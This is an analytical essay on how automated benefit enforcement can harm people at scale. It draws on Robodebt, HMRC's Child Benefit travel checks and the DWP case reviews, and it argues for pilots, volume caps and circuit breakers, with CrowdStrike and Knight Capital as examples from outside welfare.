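By the threshold formula, the programme appears worthwhile, but that result depends on the estimated savings. The Department for Work and Pensions had spent about £358 million by March 2025, or £311 a review, and claimed savings of about £4,800 for each claim with an error. Counting only the department's costs, the programme breaks even when 6.5 per cent of reviews find an error. Adding £200 of harm for each correct claim reviewed raises the threshold to about 10 per cent, half the actual rate. But the savings depend on assumptions about how long errors would have lasted. If the true savings were half as large, the threshold including harm would be almost 20 per cent, the same as the rate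 in 2024–25. In a correction to evidence it gave Parliament, the department said it had initially expected to save £7 for every £1 spent, but by March 2025 it had claimed about £3.30, using the larger total.

The harm to claimants is the least certain part of the calculation. They have two weeks to send their evidence, and their payments can be suspended if they miss the deadline. *Targeted Case Reviews* (Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues, 2023) warned early on that the reviews would burden many vulnerable people. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) is the first published empirical study of the programme, based on interviews with 22 claimants. Interviews can reveal kinds of harm that an agency has missed, but 22 are too few to estimate the average harm across more than a million reviews.

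The department is testing a machine-learning model to help choose the cases. Until now it has used simple rules and random selection. Sarah Healey, its most senior official, has said people will continue to make the decisions and the department will consider alternatives if the model performs poorly. An earlier model, which flags risky requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, was about three times better than random selection at finding likely fraud. It also referred too many people aged 45 and over and too many non-UK nationals, relative to the fraud staff confirmed. The National Audit Office notes that the department lacked the data to test eight of the nine characteristics protected by equality law, including disability.

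A better model would rank stronger cases first, but someone would still have to decide how far down the list to go. For now, the cost of an agent's time limits that, but leads are becoming cheaper. The Department for Work and Pensions announced in *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* its first notice requiring banks to flag accounts that suggest a claimant has too much in savings or has stayed abroad too long. The department says a flag does not indicate wrongdoing, and it plans to add 2,000 anti-fraud specialists. If there are still more flags than staff can examine, officials will have to choose, as Australian officials did in 2014, between leaving leads alone and finding a cheaper way to act on them.

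### Cost as a form of protection

Harry Surden, a law professor, explained in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007) how a high cost can protect people much as a legal right does. Lawmakers often see no need to forbid something that is too difficult or expensive to do on a large scale. When technology makes it easy and cheap, people lose that protection even though no legislature has voted to remove it. Australia's old limit on investigations gave this kind of protection to recipients with weak matches against them.

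Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani put prices on this kind of protection in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014). They estimated that US police spent about US$275 an hour to follow a suspect covertly with a team of five cars, and about 36 cents an hour to use a GPS tracker for 28 days. As a rule of thumb, they proposed that courts treat a new technique as an intrusion on people's reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper.

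A fall from A$300 to A$3 a case would easily meet that test. But the test doesn't measure accuracy, and an agency could avoid it by cutting costs in two fivefold steps. A large fall in cost is a good reason for an agency to seek fresh approval, with an explicit maximum number of cases, before it uses the extra capacity. A ban would be harder to justify, because benefit agencies have a legitimate duty to check claims.

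### When wider reach helps

The strongest argument for cheap enforcement is that errors are common and costly, and that patchy enforcement treats people unequally. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts Universal Credit overpayments at £6.7 billion in 2025–26, or 8.5 per cent of spending on the benefit. The rate was 12.4 per cent two years earlier. It fell as the reviews expanded, but the department had also restored checks it suspended during the pandemic, so the reviews do not explain the whole fall.

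Checking everyone does not treat people equally if the check works better for some than for others. Income averaging worked only for people with steady earnings, so it would have been unequal even if the department had applied it to every recipient. Pursuing every error is also expensive. The auditor now thinks fraud and error are unlikely to fall below 1 per cent of spending without a redesign of the benefits or spending on much more intensive controls.

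Cheap processing is more clearly useful where an agency already holds reliable information. The National Audit Office reports that the department overpaid about £62 million in 2025–26 because it did not account for people's income from other benefits, although its own records show which benefits it pays them. Software could compare those records before payment, without anyone having to search for payslips.

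Agencies can use the same capacity to find people who receive too little. British claimants received £4.9 billion less than they were eligible for in 2025–26. Mistakes by the department and other officials accounted for £1.2 billion of that. Most of the rest arose when claimants did not report changes, such as a worsening disability, so software alone could not fix it.

The US state of Massachusetts used to enrol people in subsidised health insurance automatically if they qualified for free cover but had not chosen a plan. In 2010 it stopped, and they had to choose one themselves. Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner found in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?* (2022) that this extra step cut enrolment by 33 per cent. The people who missed out were disproportionately young, healthy and poor.

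An agency can set a threshold for automatic renewal in the same way as for a debt. Suppose a benefit is worth A$1,500 to someone who qualifies, a wrong payment wastes A$1,500 of public money, and processing costs A$3. Automatic renewal is then worthwhile if the person is slightly more likely than not to qualify. Most existing recipients of a stable benefit would easily meet that threshold. The agency at the start of this section would demand repayment if there were a one in 500 chance that the person owed the money, because it counts the money it might wrongly pay out but not the harm it might do by wrongly asking for money back.

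## Estimating how many people a wrong rule would reach

An agency can make a rough estimate of the harm a new process could do before the process starts. It needs three numbers:

wrong decisions = cases per week × share wrong × weeks to stop

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all decisions are wrong and it takes 13 weeks to stop them. Staff who decide 20,000 cases a year would make 2,500 wrong decisions in that time, while software that decides 20,000 a week would make 130,000. To limit the software to 2,500 wrong decisions, someone would have to halt it within 1.75 days.

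Both speeds come from Australia, one from before Robodebt's software took over and one from after. The software did not sustain its pace of 20,000 letters a week, and the 1.16 million reviews begun between July 2016 and August 2019 averaged roughly 7,000 a week. An average like this suits an estimate covering several years. To decide how long it can safely leave a system unchecked, an agency should use the highest rate the system can reach.

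The estimate also cannot exceed the number of people the rule applies to. If a benefit has 50,000 recipients, software that processes 20,000 cases a week will reach all of them in two and a half weeks, so a monthly review of complaints would come too late to protect anyone.

### Why an average error rate hides the danger

Suppose an agency expects 5 per cent of 100,000 decisions to be wrong, and the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one case doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. The average number of wrong decisions is 5,000, and the standard deviation, or typical distance from that average, is only about 69. Nearly every batch of 100,000 would contain between 4,800 and 5,200 wrong decisions, so the agency could plan for them.

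Now suppose one rule settles all 100,000 cases, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it gets all of them wrong. The average number of wrong decisions is still 5,000, but the actual number is either zero or 100,000, with a standard deviation of about 21,800. An agency with the staff to re-examine 6,000 decisions would almost never run short if errors were independent. With the single rule, it has a one in 20 chance of facing nearly 17 times as many as it can handle.

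Most real systems fall somewhere between the two. For *n* cases, each with a chance *p* of being wrong, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

variance = *n* *p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between errors in any two cases. It is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when all the cases are right or wrong together. Each case adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, and each pairing of one case with another adds ρ times as much. Since each of the 100,000 cases pairs with 99,999 others, even a tiny correlation adds a lot to the variance.

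If ρ is just 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 69 to about 2,200. An auditor would struggle to see such a weak correlation in the files, because finding one wrong decision raises the chance that another is wrong only from 5 per cent to 5.95 per cent. Yet under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for correlated errors, more than a quarter of batches would contain more errors than the 6,000 the agency has room to correct. The exact frequency depends on how the errors cluster.

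Dividing the work between separate rules lowers the correlation. If 20 rules each covered 5,000 cases, and each had its own 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the standard deviation of the number of errors would be about 4,900. The average would not change, but a single mistake could reach only 5,000 people. But the agency would need a good reason to treat the groups differently, and 20 rules are harder to check than one.

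Automation may still be the better choice if it makes errors rarer. If the single rule has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the average falls to 2,000 wrong decisions, below the 5,000 that staff would make, but the standard deviation is still 14,000. The agency is accepting a small chance of a very large failure in return for fewer mistakes on average. This choice is easier to defend if the agency can stop the system early.

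### Human errors can be correlated too

Engineers encountered this problem with backup equipment. Suppose each of two safety pumps fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 times. But a bad batch of oil or a mistake in the maintenance manual can disable both. In *A Reliability Model for Common Mode Failures in Redundant Safety Systems* (1975), the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed accounting for this with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its backup. If that fraction is 10 per cent, both pumps fail together about once in 925 times instead of once in 10,000.

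A second official who checks the first official's decisions is a backup of this kind, and if both follow the same guidance, both will miss a mistake in it. People can also make the same mistake without any contact. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 programs to the same specification, then ran each program through a million tests. Several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Officials working separately may likewise make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

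*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, separates two kinds of error in human judgement. Bias is an average error in one direction, and noise is unwanted variation between judgements that should agree. At one insurance company, the prices that two underwriters set for the same case typically differed by 55 per cent, while executives had expected about 10 per cent. Software that applies a fixed rule removes this variation, which benefits people whose result would otherwise depend on which official handled their case.

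Removing random variation from decisions does not remove bias. Suppose officers' debt calculations are typically A$300 too high or too low, equally often, and software makes every debt A$300 too high. The typical error in a single debt is A$300 in both cases. Over 100,000 debts, the officers' errors largely cancel out, leaving the total typically wrong by about A$95,000, while the software overcharges people by A$30 million. But each person an officer overcharges still loses money, even if someone else pays too little.

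Income apportionment, the Australian practice of spreading the income on a payslip across two benefit fortnights, shows that staff can also make large systematic errors. In an analysis published by the Office of Impact Analysis, Australia's Department of Social Services counts around 5.5 million debts, involving about three million people, that apportionment may have altered. Staff had used apportionment in 63 per cent of a sample of 970 debts. If that share holds for all 5.5 million, the practice altered about 3.5 million debts, compared with about 470,000 debts based wholly or partly on averaging under Robodebt. The sample covered only payments after 2003, so the total is uncertain.

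Apportionment ended in December 2020 and the debt records go back to 1993, so it altered about 2,400 debts a week on average. Software deciding 20,000 cases a week, half of them wrongly, would make 10,000 wrong decisions a week, about four times as many. Apportionment reached more debts than Robodebt because it lasted so much longer. The Parliamentary Library reports that officials traced it back to at least 1991 but could not establish when or why it began. Shared training or guidance could explain why so many staff did it, but nobody has shown where they learned it.

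### The parts of the time to stop

If an agency relies on the people affected to reveal a fault, four things have to happen before the fault stops, and faster processing speeds up only one of them.

| Part of the time to stop | What determines how long it takes | Effect of faster processing |
|---|---|---|
| The person receives notice | correct addresses, delivery, time allowed for a reply | none |
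| The person objects | finding records, getting advice, reaching the agency | none, or slower if help lines fill up |
| Someone recognises a pattern | how many similar objections reach the same place | faster, because objections build up sooner |
| Someone with authority acts | legal advice, approval, willingness to stop | none |

Some people never receive the notice. Meers and colleagues point out that many of the people the Robodebt software wrote to no longer received benefits and had no reason to keep their addresses up to date. The Mandarin's *Centrelink's debt recovery system* reports that the department first allowed 21 days for a reply and later extended this to 28. The longer deadline was fairer, but at 20,000 letters a week the department would have sent 80,000 before the first recipients' 28 days ran out. Those letters need not all become debts if the department can withdraw them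 in time.

Objecting also takes time. Through the software, the department asked people for earnings from up to six financial years earlier, but Meers and colleagues note that its website advised them to keep their income records for six months. Louise Macleod, an official at the Ombudsman's office, told the royal commission that many benefit recipients lacked the means to go to a tribunal or the Federal Court, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023).

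Few people complained to the Commonwealth Ombudsman either. The Ombudsman told the Senate that the office had received 331 complaints about the online system's debts between November 2016 and March 2017. The department had sent automated debt notices to 126,571 people in 2016. That is very roughly one complaint for every 400 people, though the periods don't match and some of the debts were correct. Others complained to the department, their member of parliament or the press.

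Suppose one in 400 wrong decisions leads to a complaint, and an ombudsman needs 100 complaints to recognise the pattern. The ombudsman would then recognise it only after 40,000 wrong decisions, however quickly cases are processed. If half of decisions are wrong, staff deciding 20,000 cases a year would reach that number in four years, and software deciding 20,000 a week would reach it in four weeks.

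The other three parts take the same time in both processes. If they add up to 13 weeks, staff make another 2,500 wrong decisions and the software makes another 130,000. The totals are 42,500 and 170,000, so a process 52 times as fast makes four times as many wrong decisions. The basic estimate gives a larger gap because it uses the same time to stop for both speeds. In practice, a fast fault can be easier to notice, because 100 complaints spread over four years may not look like a pattern. The slow process could therefore go far beyond 42,500, or it might never reach that total if officers saw contrary evidence in the files.

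The Robodebt software's faults drew attention fairly quickly. The National Anti-Corruption Commission records that the Ombudsman's office was tracking a high number of complaints by October 2016, the month after the full release. On 8 November, an internal department report mentioned an emerging pattern of appeals but did not treat it as concerning. Later that month, a department lawyer recommended waiving a disputed debt of A$2,495, partly because defending it would cost more than the debt and partly because the data-matching process might come up at a hearing. The waiver would help that person but remove a chance for the tribunal to examine the method. In December, complaints about debts and data matching almost tripled.

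The last part took much longer. During the worst of the press coverage, the head of the department, its chief lawyer and its most senior specialist in benefits law were all on leave, and their stand-ins knew little about the subject. The department paused the system in January 2017 to improve it, then resumed. The government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaging did not comply with the law, and it continued until that November. The department had recorded a pattern in the appeals about two months after the full release, but the demands went on for another three years. Stopping the scheme within 13 weeks of the full release would have ended it before Christmas 2016.

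### Wrong decisions do different amounts of harm

The formula gives only the number of wrong decisions. To estimate the total harm, the agency has to multiply that number by the average harm of a wrong decision. The Robodebt demands were about A$4,000 per person with an averaged debt. Recalculating an apportioned debt typically changed it by less than A$100, and not always downwards. Apportionment therefore probably wrongly took far less money from people than Robodebt did, though it altered about seven times as many debts.

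A fault that reaches far fewer people can do more harm to each of them. A 2022 Australian law required decision-makers to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before cancelling their payments for failing to meet obligations such as attending interviews. The automated system went on cancelling payments without this human step. AAP's *welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* puts the number affected at 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, or about eight a week, while Brookes's *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* gives a total of more than 1,000. Brookes also reports that the Ombudsman thought the effect on vulnerable people might have been "catastrophic". An agency that ranked faults only by the number of people affected would probably put this one near the bottom.

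Even within one scheme, a few severe cases can make up most of the harm. If 99 per cent of people lose A$200 each and 1 per cent suffer harm worth A$50,000 each, the average is A$698, and the 1 per cent account for 72 per cent of the total. A small sample might include none of these severe cases, so an agency should separately estimate the harm to people who lose their only income or have serious health problems.

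### When a shared fault is easier to repair

A shared fault can be easier to fix than scattered mistakes because the agency may be able to correct every decision at once. In May 2020 the Australian government promised to refund or cancel all debts based on averaged income, without first working out what each person had earned. Some people who had been overpaid would benefit, but nobody had to find old payslips to get a refund.

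That was reasonable because averaging alone could not establish that a debt existed. Apportionment, however, usually changed only the size of a debt. According to the Department of Social Services' analysis, the person still owed something in over 90 per cent of recalculated cases. Cancelling all the debts that might be affected would therefore have meant refunding about A$4 billion, most of which people had owed.

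Correcting each debt individually would have taken from 7.5 hours for a simple case to 30 for a complex one, according to the same analysis. For 3.5 million debts, at 1,700 working hours a year, that is about 15,000 to 62,000 years of one person's work. The government instead validated the old calculations by law, in a bill that also provided for a one-off waiver of around 1.2 million small debts that the agency had not yet calculated, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025*.

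## Running a pilot that can find the error

To estimate the harm from a wrong rule, an agency needs to know what share of its decisions will be wrong. It can measure this before launch with a pilot that runs the new process on a small number of real cases. Robodebt went through four trials before its full release. The UK tax authority spent most of 2024 on a pilot, then wrongly stopped child benefit for thousands of families in 2025. Both agencies judged their trials mainly by how many cases ended in a debt or a lost entitlement, outcomes that a faulty process can produce as easily as a sound one.

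### What a pilot has to establish

A pilot team should compare decisions with evidence from outside the process. For a debt based on averaged income, that means payroll records for each fortnight.

The team also has to check the cases of people who do not reply. Some have no answer to give, but others have moved, are ill or did not understand the letter. If the new process treats silence as an admission, the team should pick some of these people at random and establish the facts without their help, for instance by asking their employers.

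Lawyers need to confirm that the rule is lawful before the pilot starts, because even a small pilot makes demands on real people.

Support staff have to be able to explain the decisions. Glenn describes Mr J, who received a Robodebt demand for A$92.28 and spent more than an hour and a half on three phone calls without learning how the department had calculated the debt. The department removed it after he told staff what he had earned. A pilot team can time such calls and ask staff to explain a few debts chosen at random.

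### Sample, comparison group, waiting period and pass mark

The pilot should use a random sample of all the cases the system will eventually process, including the weakest leads. The team can add cases from groups for whom the rule seems likely to fail, such as casual workers, and report those results separately.

Staff can compare the two methods on the same cases by calculating each debt from averaged income, then obtaining the payroll records and calculating it again. They don't send out the averaged debt, so nobody receives a false demand. In early 2015 the Australian department could have applied averaging to finished files that already held payroll records, and added a sample of lower-ranked leads. To learn how people respond to a new letter or website, the team has to assign them at random to the old process or the new one.

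The waiting period must be long enough for people to object and for staff to deal with their objections. Ms C, whose case Glenn also describes, received her first letter on 14 October 2016 and later a demand for A$4,386.09. The department reduced it to A$507.55 on 17 January 2017. A pilot that closed after two months would have recorded the larger sum as a success.

The agency should write down the pilot's pass mark before it sees any results. The mark needs to cover wrong decisions as well as money. The agency must also decide in advance what happens if the pilot fails.

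### How many cases are enough

Suppose a team verifies *n* randomly chosen cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate still reasonably consistent with the result, about 3/*n*.

If a pilot finds no errors in 1,000 verified cases, the true error rate could still be about 0.3 per cent. The Australian department planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17, so at that rate about 2,350 would have been wrong.

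The team cannot set any such limit from unverified cases. If it verifies 200 cases out of 1,000 and finds no errors, but the other 800 people never reply, the overall error rate could be anywhere from zero to about 80 per cent. If it verifies none, the rate could be as high as 100 per cent.

A serious common-cause error is much easier to find. If one in five averaged debts were wrong, a team that checked 30 of them at random against payroll records would miss the problem only about once in 800 attempts.

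The pass mark also affects the sample size. Suppose the agency wants to reject any system that gets 2 per cent or more of its decisions wrong. It could verify 149 cases and allow no errors, but a system with only a 0.5 per cent error rate would fail more than half the time. If it verified 1,000 cases and allowed up to 12 errors, a system with a 2 per cent error rate would fail about 96 times in 100, and one with a 0.5 per cent rate would almost always pass.

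A sample large enough to estimate the average can still miss a small group. If a rule fails for one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37 per cent chance of including none of those affected. Across 783,000 cases, the rule would fail for about 783 people.

### Four Robodebt trials without a payroll check

The department's first trial, in November 2014, was a desk analysis in which staff applied averaging to past records and worked out hypothetical debts. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that 94 per cent of cases for 2010–11 showed an overpayment. Between 2007 and 2010, officers who contacted people had dropped at least 17 per cent of discrepancies, so at most about 83 per cent could have become debts. The cases may have differed, but the gap suggested that averaging was creating debts that an officer would have ruled out.

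The 13.06 per cent rise in debts under averaging also came from the desk work. An overall figure like this can hide very different errors. If ten people each owe A$1,000, a 13.06 per cent increase brings the total to A$11,306. Each person might be charged about A$131 too much, or nine might have the right debt while the tenth is charged A$2,306. Staff could have listed the differences case by case and investigated the largest. Instead, the figure went into the planning assumptions for a proposal to save money.

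The 2015 pilot had two stages. The first covered 1,000 people at two sites. Staff at one site averaged each person's earnings before speaking to them, and staff at the other did so during the call. The second stage covered 1,600 people from several risk categories and three financial years. Contact-centre staff calculated the simpler debts and passed the harder ones to a specialist team. The department wanted to find the best way to organise the work, test a new letter and see whether people would accept the tax office's figures. The pilot compared different ways of doing the same calculation, so it could not show whether the calculation was right.

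Glenn reports that the average debt was A$2,546.21. Only 40 per cent of people got in touch after the first letter, and half of those agreed to use the tax office's figures. In about 80 per cent of cases, then, people either did not respond or accepted an annual total, so the department did not learn from them what they had earned in a particular fortnight. In a pilot of 2,600 people, that is about 2,080 cases.

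People lodged 45 appeals, about 2 per cent, which was below the department's normal rate. By the time of the pilot's final report, reviewers had decided eight of these appeals and changed the result in seven. These results were a good reason to obtain payroll records for some of the people who had not appealed, even though most of the changes corrected slight miscalculations and people who appeal are not a random sample.

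The timing also made it hard for the pilot to stop the scheme. Glenn writes that the department ran the pilot before seeking government approval, but the final report is dated 25 August 2015, five months after a cabinet committee approved the scheme and almost two months after the manual phase began.

The manual phase of 2015–16 was by far the largest trial, with 100,000 cases. Officers could have chosen 1,000 of them at random and written to the employers. At the old rate of 20,000 investigations a year, this would have taken less than three weeks. But the department treated the phase as the start of the rollout and had told officers to stop asking employers for records. The phase was also a poor test of the website, because everyone who replied spoke to an officer.

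The department then released 1,000 cases into the online system in July 2016. This was its first chance to see how people managed without an officer. It had planned the full release for that month but postponed it only until September, which left about two months for letters, replies, debt notices and objections. Scott Britton, a manager on the project, told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that he had resisted pressure to go live. The software was unfinished, the letters were poor and many people could not use an online service. The full release went ahead while he was on leave.

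Fixing those faults would not have corrected the debts, because the rule used to calculate them, averaging income, was wrong. In February 2017 a redesign team tested the system with 26 users and made it easier to use, but the department kept averaging income until November 2019.

### Child benefit and the missing employment check

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. People who move abroad usually lose their entitlement, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find people who had moved abroad using travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry.

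The law that allowed the two departments to share the records required a pilot. HMRC sent the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and 4,262 of them appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. HMRC knew the records were unreliable, partly because they included people who had booked a flight but not taken it. Experienced staff therefore checked HMRC's payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn, for signs that these claimants still had jobs in the UK, and took 527 people off the list. After a few other checks, HMRC stopped payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the country.

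HMRC judged 61 per cent of them ineligible, compared with 50 per cent in its other Child Benefit checks. It expected to save £14 for every £1 spent, and a government board recommended wider use. But the other 39 per cent, or 1,411 claimants, had lost their payments while they proved they were entitled to them. The pilot revealed this harm, but HMRC had not set a limit on how much was acceptable. The 61 per cent probably also includes some eligible people, because HMRC ended payments to those who did not reply.

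HMRC then changed the process it had just tested. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it thought the employment check was too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them. At a workshop in May 2025, operational staff moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. They also replaced a six-page letter with a 14-page one for people who had travelled to most European countries. The period covered by the travel records had also grown from 12 months to five years, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

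The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reports that Simon Pilbrow lost his Child Benefit because HMRC had no record of his return from a five-day family holiday in Vienna in 2023. The pilot's 12-month period would not have covered that trip.

The National Audit Office compared the outcomes of the pilot and the 2025 rollout, as they stood in April 2026.

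| Outcome | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by the employment check | 527 (13%), before payments stopped | 5,327 (22%), after payments stopped |
| Found eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Dropping the employment check was a mistake, but it explains only part of the harm. If HMRC had repeated the pilot exactly, with the same results, it would still have stopped payments to about 8,000 eligible families out of 23,794 matches. In the actual rollout, it stopped payments to 14,156 eligible families. MPs and the press concentrated on the missing check. BBC News' *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reports that Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, called dropping it a "costly error".

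Many reports give a higher figure. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reports that HMRC's head, John-Paul Marks, told the committee in January 2026 that 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants had their payments back by the end of December. Big Issue reported this as 17,048 people losing their benefit by mistake. But if the later figures cover the same people, HMRC went on to find at least 2,264 of them ineligible. Marks's earlier letter to the committee gave a figure that was too low, 3,673 confirmed mistakes, because it counted only cases that HMRC had resolved by 31 October, according to The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*.

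The 14,156 is not exact either. Once the problems emerged, HMRC let people confirm by telephone that they were eligible, without documents, and it thinks this explains why it found fewer people ineligible than in the pilot. Some of those it cleared may have moved abroad, and some people in the pilot who had not moved may have been unable to provide the documents it required. HMRC could have settled this by checking a random sample from both groups against independent evidence, such as school attendance.

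HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, had decided to stop each payment, so a human step remained at the point of decision. As in Robodebt's manual phase, the staff were acting without the evidence that their predecessors had gathered.

HMRC started slowly, which gave it a chance to catch the fault early. It opened about 2,000 enquiries between late July and mid-September 2025, then raised the pace to as many as 5,240 a week. If staff had run the employment check on those first 2,000 cases, they would probably have found around 450 people with UK jobs before HMRC stopped payments to nearly 22,000 more claimants.

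The pilot could also have exposed a problem in Northern Ireland. People who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin appeared never to have returned. The 2025 rollout affected about 800 Northern Ireland residents. If Northern Ireland residents made up the same share of the pilot's matches, the pilot included about 140 of them, enough for HMRC to have noticed the problem if it had broken down the results by region.

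### The restart at 50 cases a week

HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October and restarted in March 2026 with a staged rollout. It opened at most 50 new cases a week, and a separate team checked how each was handled. Staff also telephoned claimants to find out whether they had understood the letters. HMRC brought back the employment check before first contact and added ferry and Channel Tunnel records. Payments now continued for at least a month while people replied.

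In the four busiest weeks of 2025, HMRC opened about 17,500 enquiries, most of them before the claimants' month to reply had run out. At 50 a week, it would open 200 in the same time. Once staff had resolved those 200, HMRC could estimate the share of eligible people among them to within about seven percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a fault as large as the one in 2025.

HMRC raised the limit to 100 a week in the second half of April. It had at first excluded everyone in Northern Ireland, but it brought back those who had travelled somewhere other than Ireland after finding that their rate of ineligible claims was similar to the rest of the UK's. The restart has worked in that HMRC kept the numbers small and used early results to decide whom to include. HMRC has not published final outcomes, so it is not yet known whether the decisions are more accurate. A director-led group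 decides on each increase based on performance. A published maximum for the share of eligible people contacted would make it harder for the group to raise the limit under pressure.

### What a pilot cannot settle

A pilot cannot show that a rule is lawful. In mid-2016 Australian officials were discussing a tribunal decision that had set aside a debt because of doubts about the evidence for fortnightly pay. On 22 June another decision upheld a debt based on averaging, on the grounds that there was no other way to calculate it. A pilot in which only the second person appealed would have seemed to confirm the method, although government lawyers had already doubted it in December 2014.

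Small pilots also get unusual attention. HMRC used experienced staff for its pilot and temporary staff for the rollout. People in Australia's 2015 pilot dealt with staff by telephone, while those who came later had a website. An agency should test a process with the staff and support it will have at full scale. If it later changes the data, the checks, the letters or the staff, it should go back to a small number of cases. HMRC did not have to report changes made after the pilot, and the board that approved its plan did not learn of them beforehand. The board now asks agencies once a year whether they have changed anything, but HMRC's rollout went wrong within three months.

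Testing also costs money. HMRC originally estimated that it lost £10 million to £30 million a year to claimants who had left the country, and it considered that estimate conservative. On those figures, another three months of testing would have cost between £2.5 million and £7.5 million. But the failed rollout led to a four-month halt anyway, and HMRC puts the savings from those cases at £60 million, compared with the £128 million it first expected for the year.

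A short pilot is easier to justify when the new process pays people what they are owed. If the process would pay 10,000 people a month six weeks sooner, a three-month pilot makes almost 30,000 people wait six weeks longer than necessary. The agency can shorten the pilot by verifying more cases at once, but it still has to wait for people to reply and object.

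## Limiting how many people a running system can harm

A system can pass a well-designed pilot and still go wrong later, for instance when employers change how they report wages or a programmer edits a rule. The agency therefore needs limits that apply while the system runs, even before anyone knows of a fault. It can cap the number of decisions, install a circuit breaker, audit a random sample, delay the effect of decisions, or require staff to make any decision that goes against a person. Each control misses some faults, so an agency usually needs several.

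### Capping the number of decisions

A volume cap limits how many decisions a system can issue in a week. HMRC restarted its Child Benefit checks with a cap of 50 new cases a week. The cap deliberately replaces the limit that staff shortages used to impose.

A cap on the number of decisions works against every kind of fault, because nobody has to detect anything first. But it only slows the harm, since a system capped at 2,000 decisions a week can still make 104,000 in a year. Programmers should build the cap into the software that issues the decisions, because managers can ignore a limit in a project plan when they want to clear a backlog.

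Limiting how many cases the system may decide causes delays. If 3,000 people a week apply for a benefit and the system may decide only 2,000 of those claims, the queue grows by 1,000 a week unless staff decide the rest. If the system handles debts, the agency collects some of the money later.

An agency can calculate the cap from the number of disputed decisions its staff could re-examine within an acceptable time. Suppose they could re-examine 6,000, and a fault would run for three weeks before the agency stopped it. A cap of 2,000 decisions a week would limit the errors to 6,000, even if every decision was wrong.

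Software engineers limit the reach of a new version with a staged rollout. They install it first on a small group of machines, called a canary, and restore the old version if those machines fail.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes an update that the security company released without these stages. Its software protects Windows computers and receives frequent updates about new kinds of attack. In February 2024 the company introduced a type of update with 21 fields, but the code supplied values for only 20. Nobody noticed for five months, because the tests and the first real updates had a wildcard in the last field, which matches anything, so the program never had to look up a 21st value. On 19 July an update required one. The program read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*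 puts the number of affected systems at more than 8 million.

The company has since corrected the number of inputs and made the program check the length of the list before reading it. It now releases these updates to successively wider groups, waiting after each one, and lets customers choose when to receive them. If the first group had contained 1 per cent of the machines that crashed, about 80,000 would have failed.

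A short wait is enough to reveal a crashed computer, because a crash is easy to notice. But a false debt looks like a true one until someone obtains the payslips, so a benefit agency has to wait for a completed audit before each increase in volume.

### Circuit breakers and Knight Capital

A circuit breaker can act much faster than an audit because it uses figures the system already produces. It might halt new notices if the average debt doubles overnight, or if the software issues more decisions in an hour than it normally does in a day. It is cheap to run, and its main drawback is the occasional false alarm. But it misses faults present from the start. Robodebt's averaging rule produced false debts from the first day, so there was no sudden change to detect.

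Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than US$460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the loss to a single server. Knight had a limit that could have served as a circuit breaker, but had not connected it to anything.

In late July a technician copied new trading code to only seven of Knight's eight servers. The eighth still held code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a switch that had once activated the old code, so orders carrying that switch activated it again on the eighth server. A change in 2005 had moved the counter that tracked when a customer's order was complete, so the old code kept trading after it had filled the orders. It produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight had installed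 the new code in stages, but the trading programme that used it did not begin until 1 August, so the stages tested very little.

Before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The unwanted shares built up in an account with a limit of US$2 million, but exceeding the limit did not stop the trading. Knight ended up with positions of about US$6.65 billion. At the average rate these positions grew, the account would have passed its limit in about a second. While trading continued, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those as well. They should have disconnected the system before looking for the cause.

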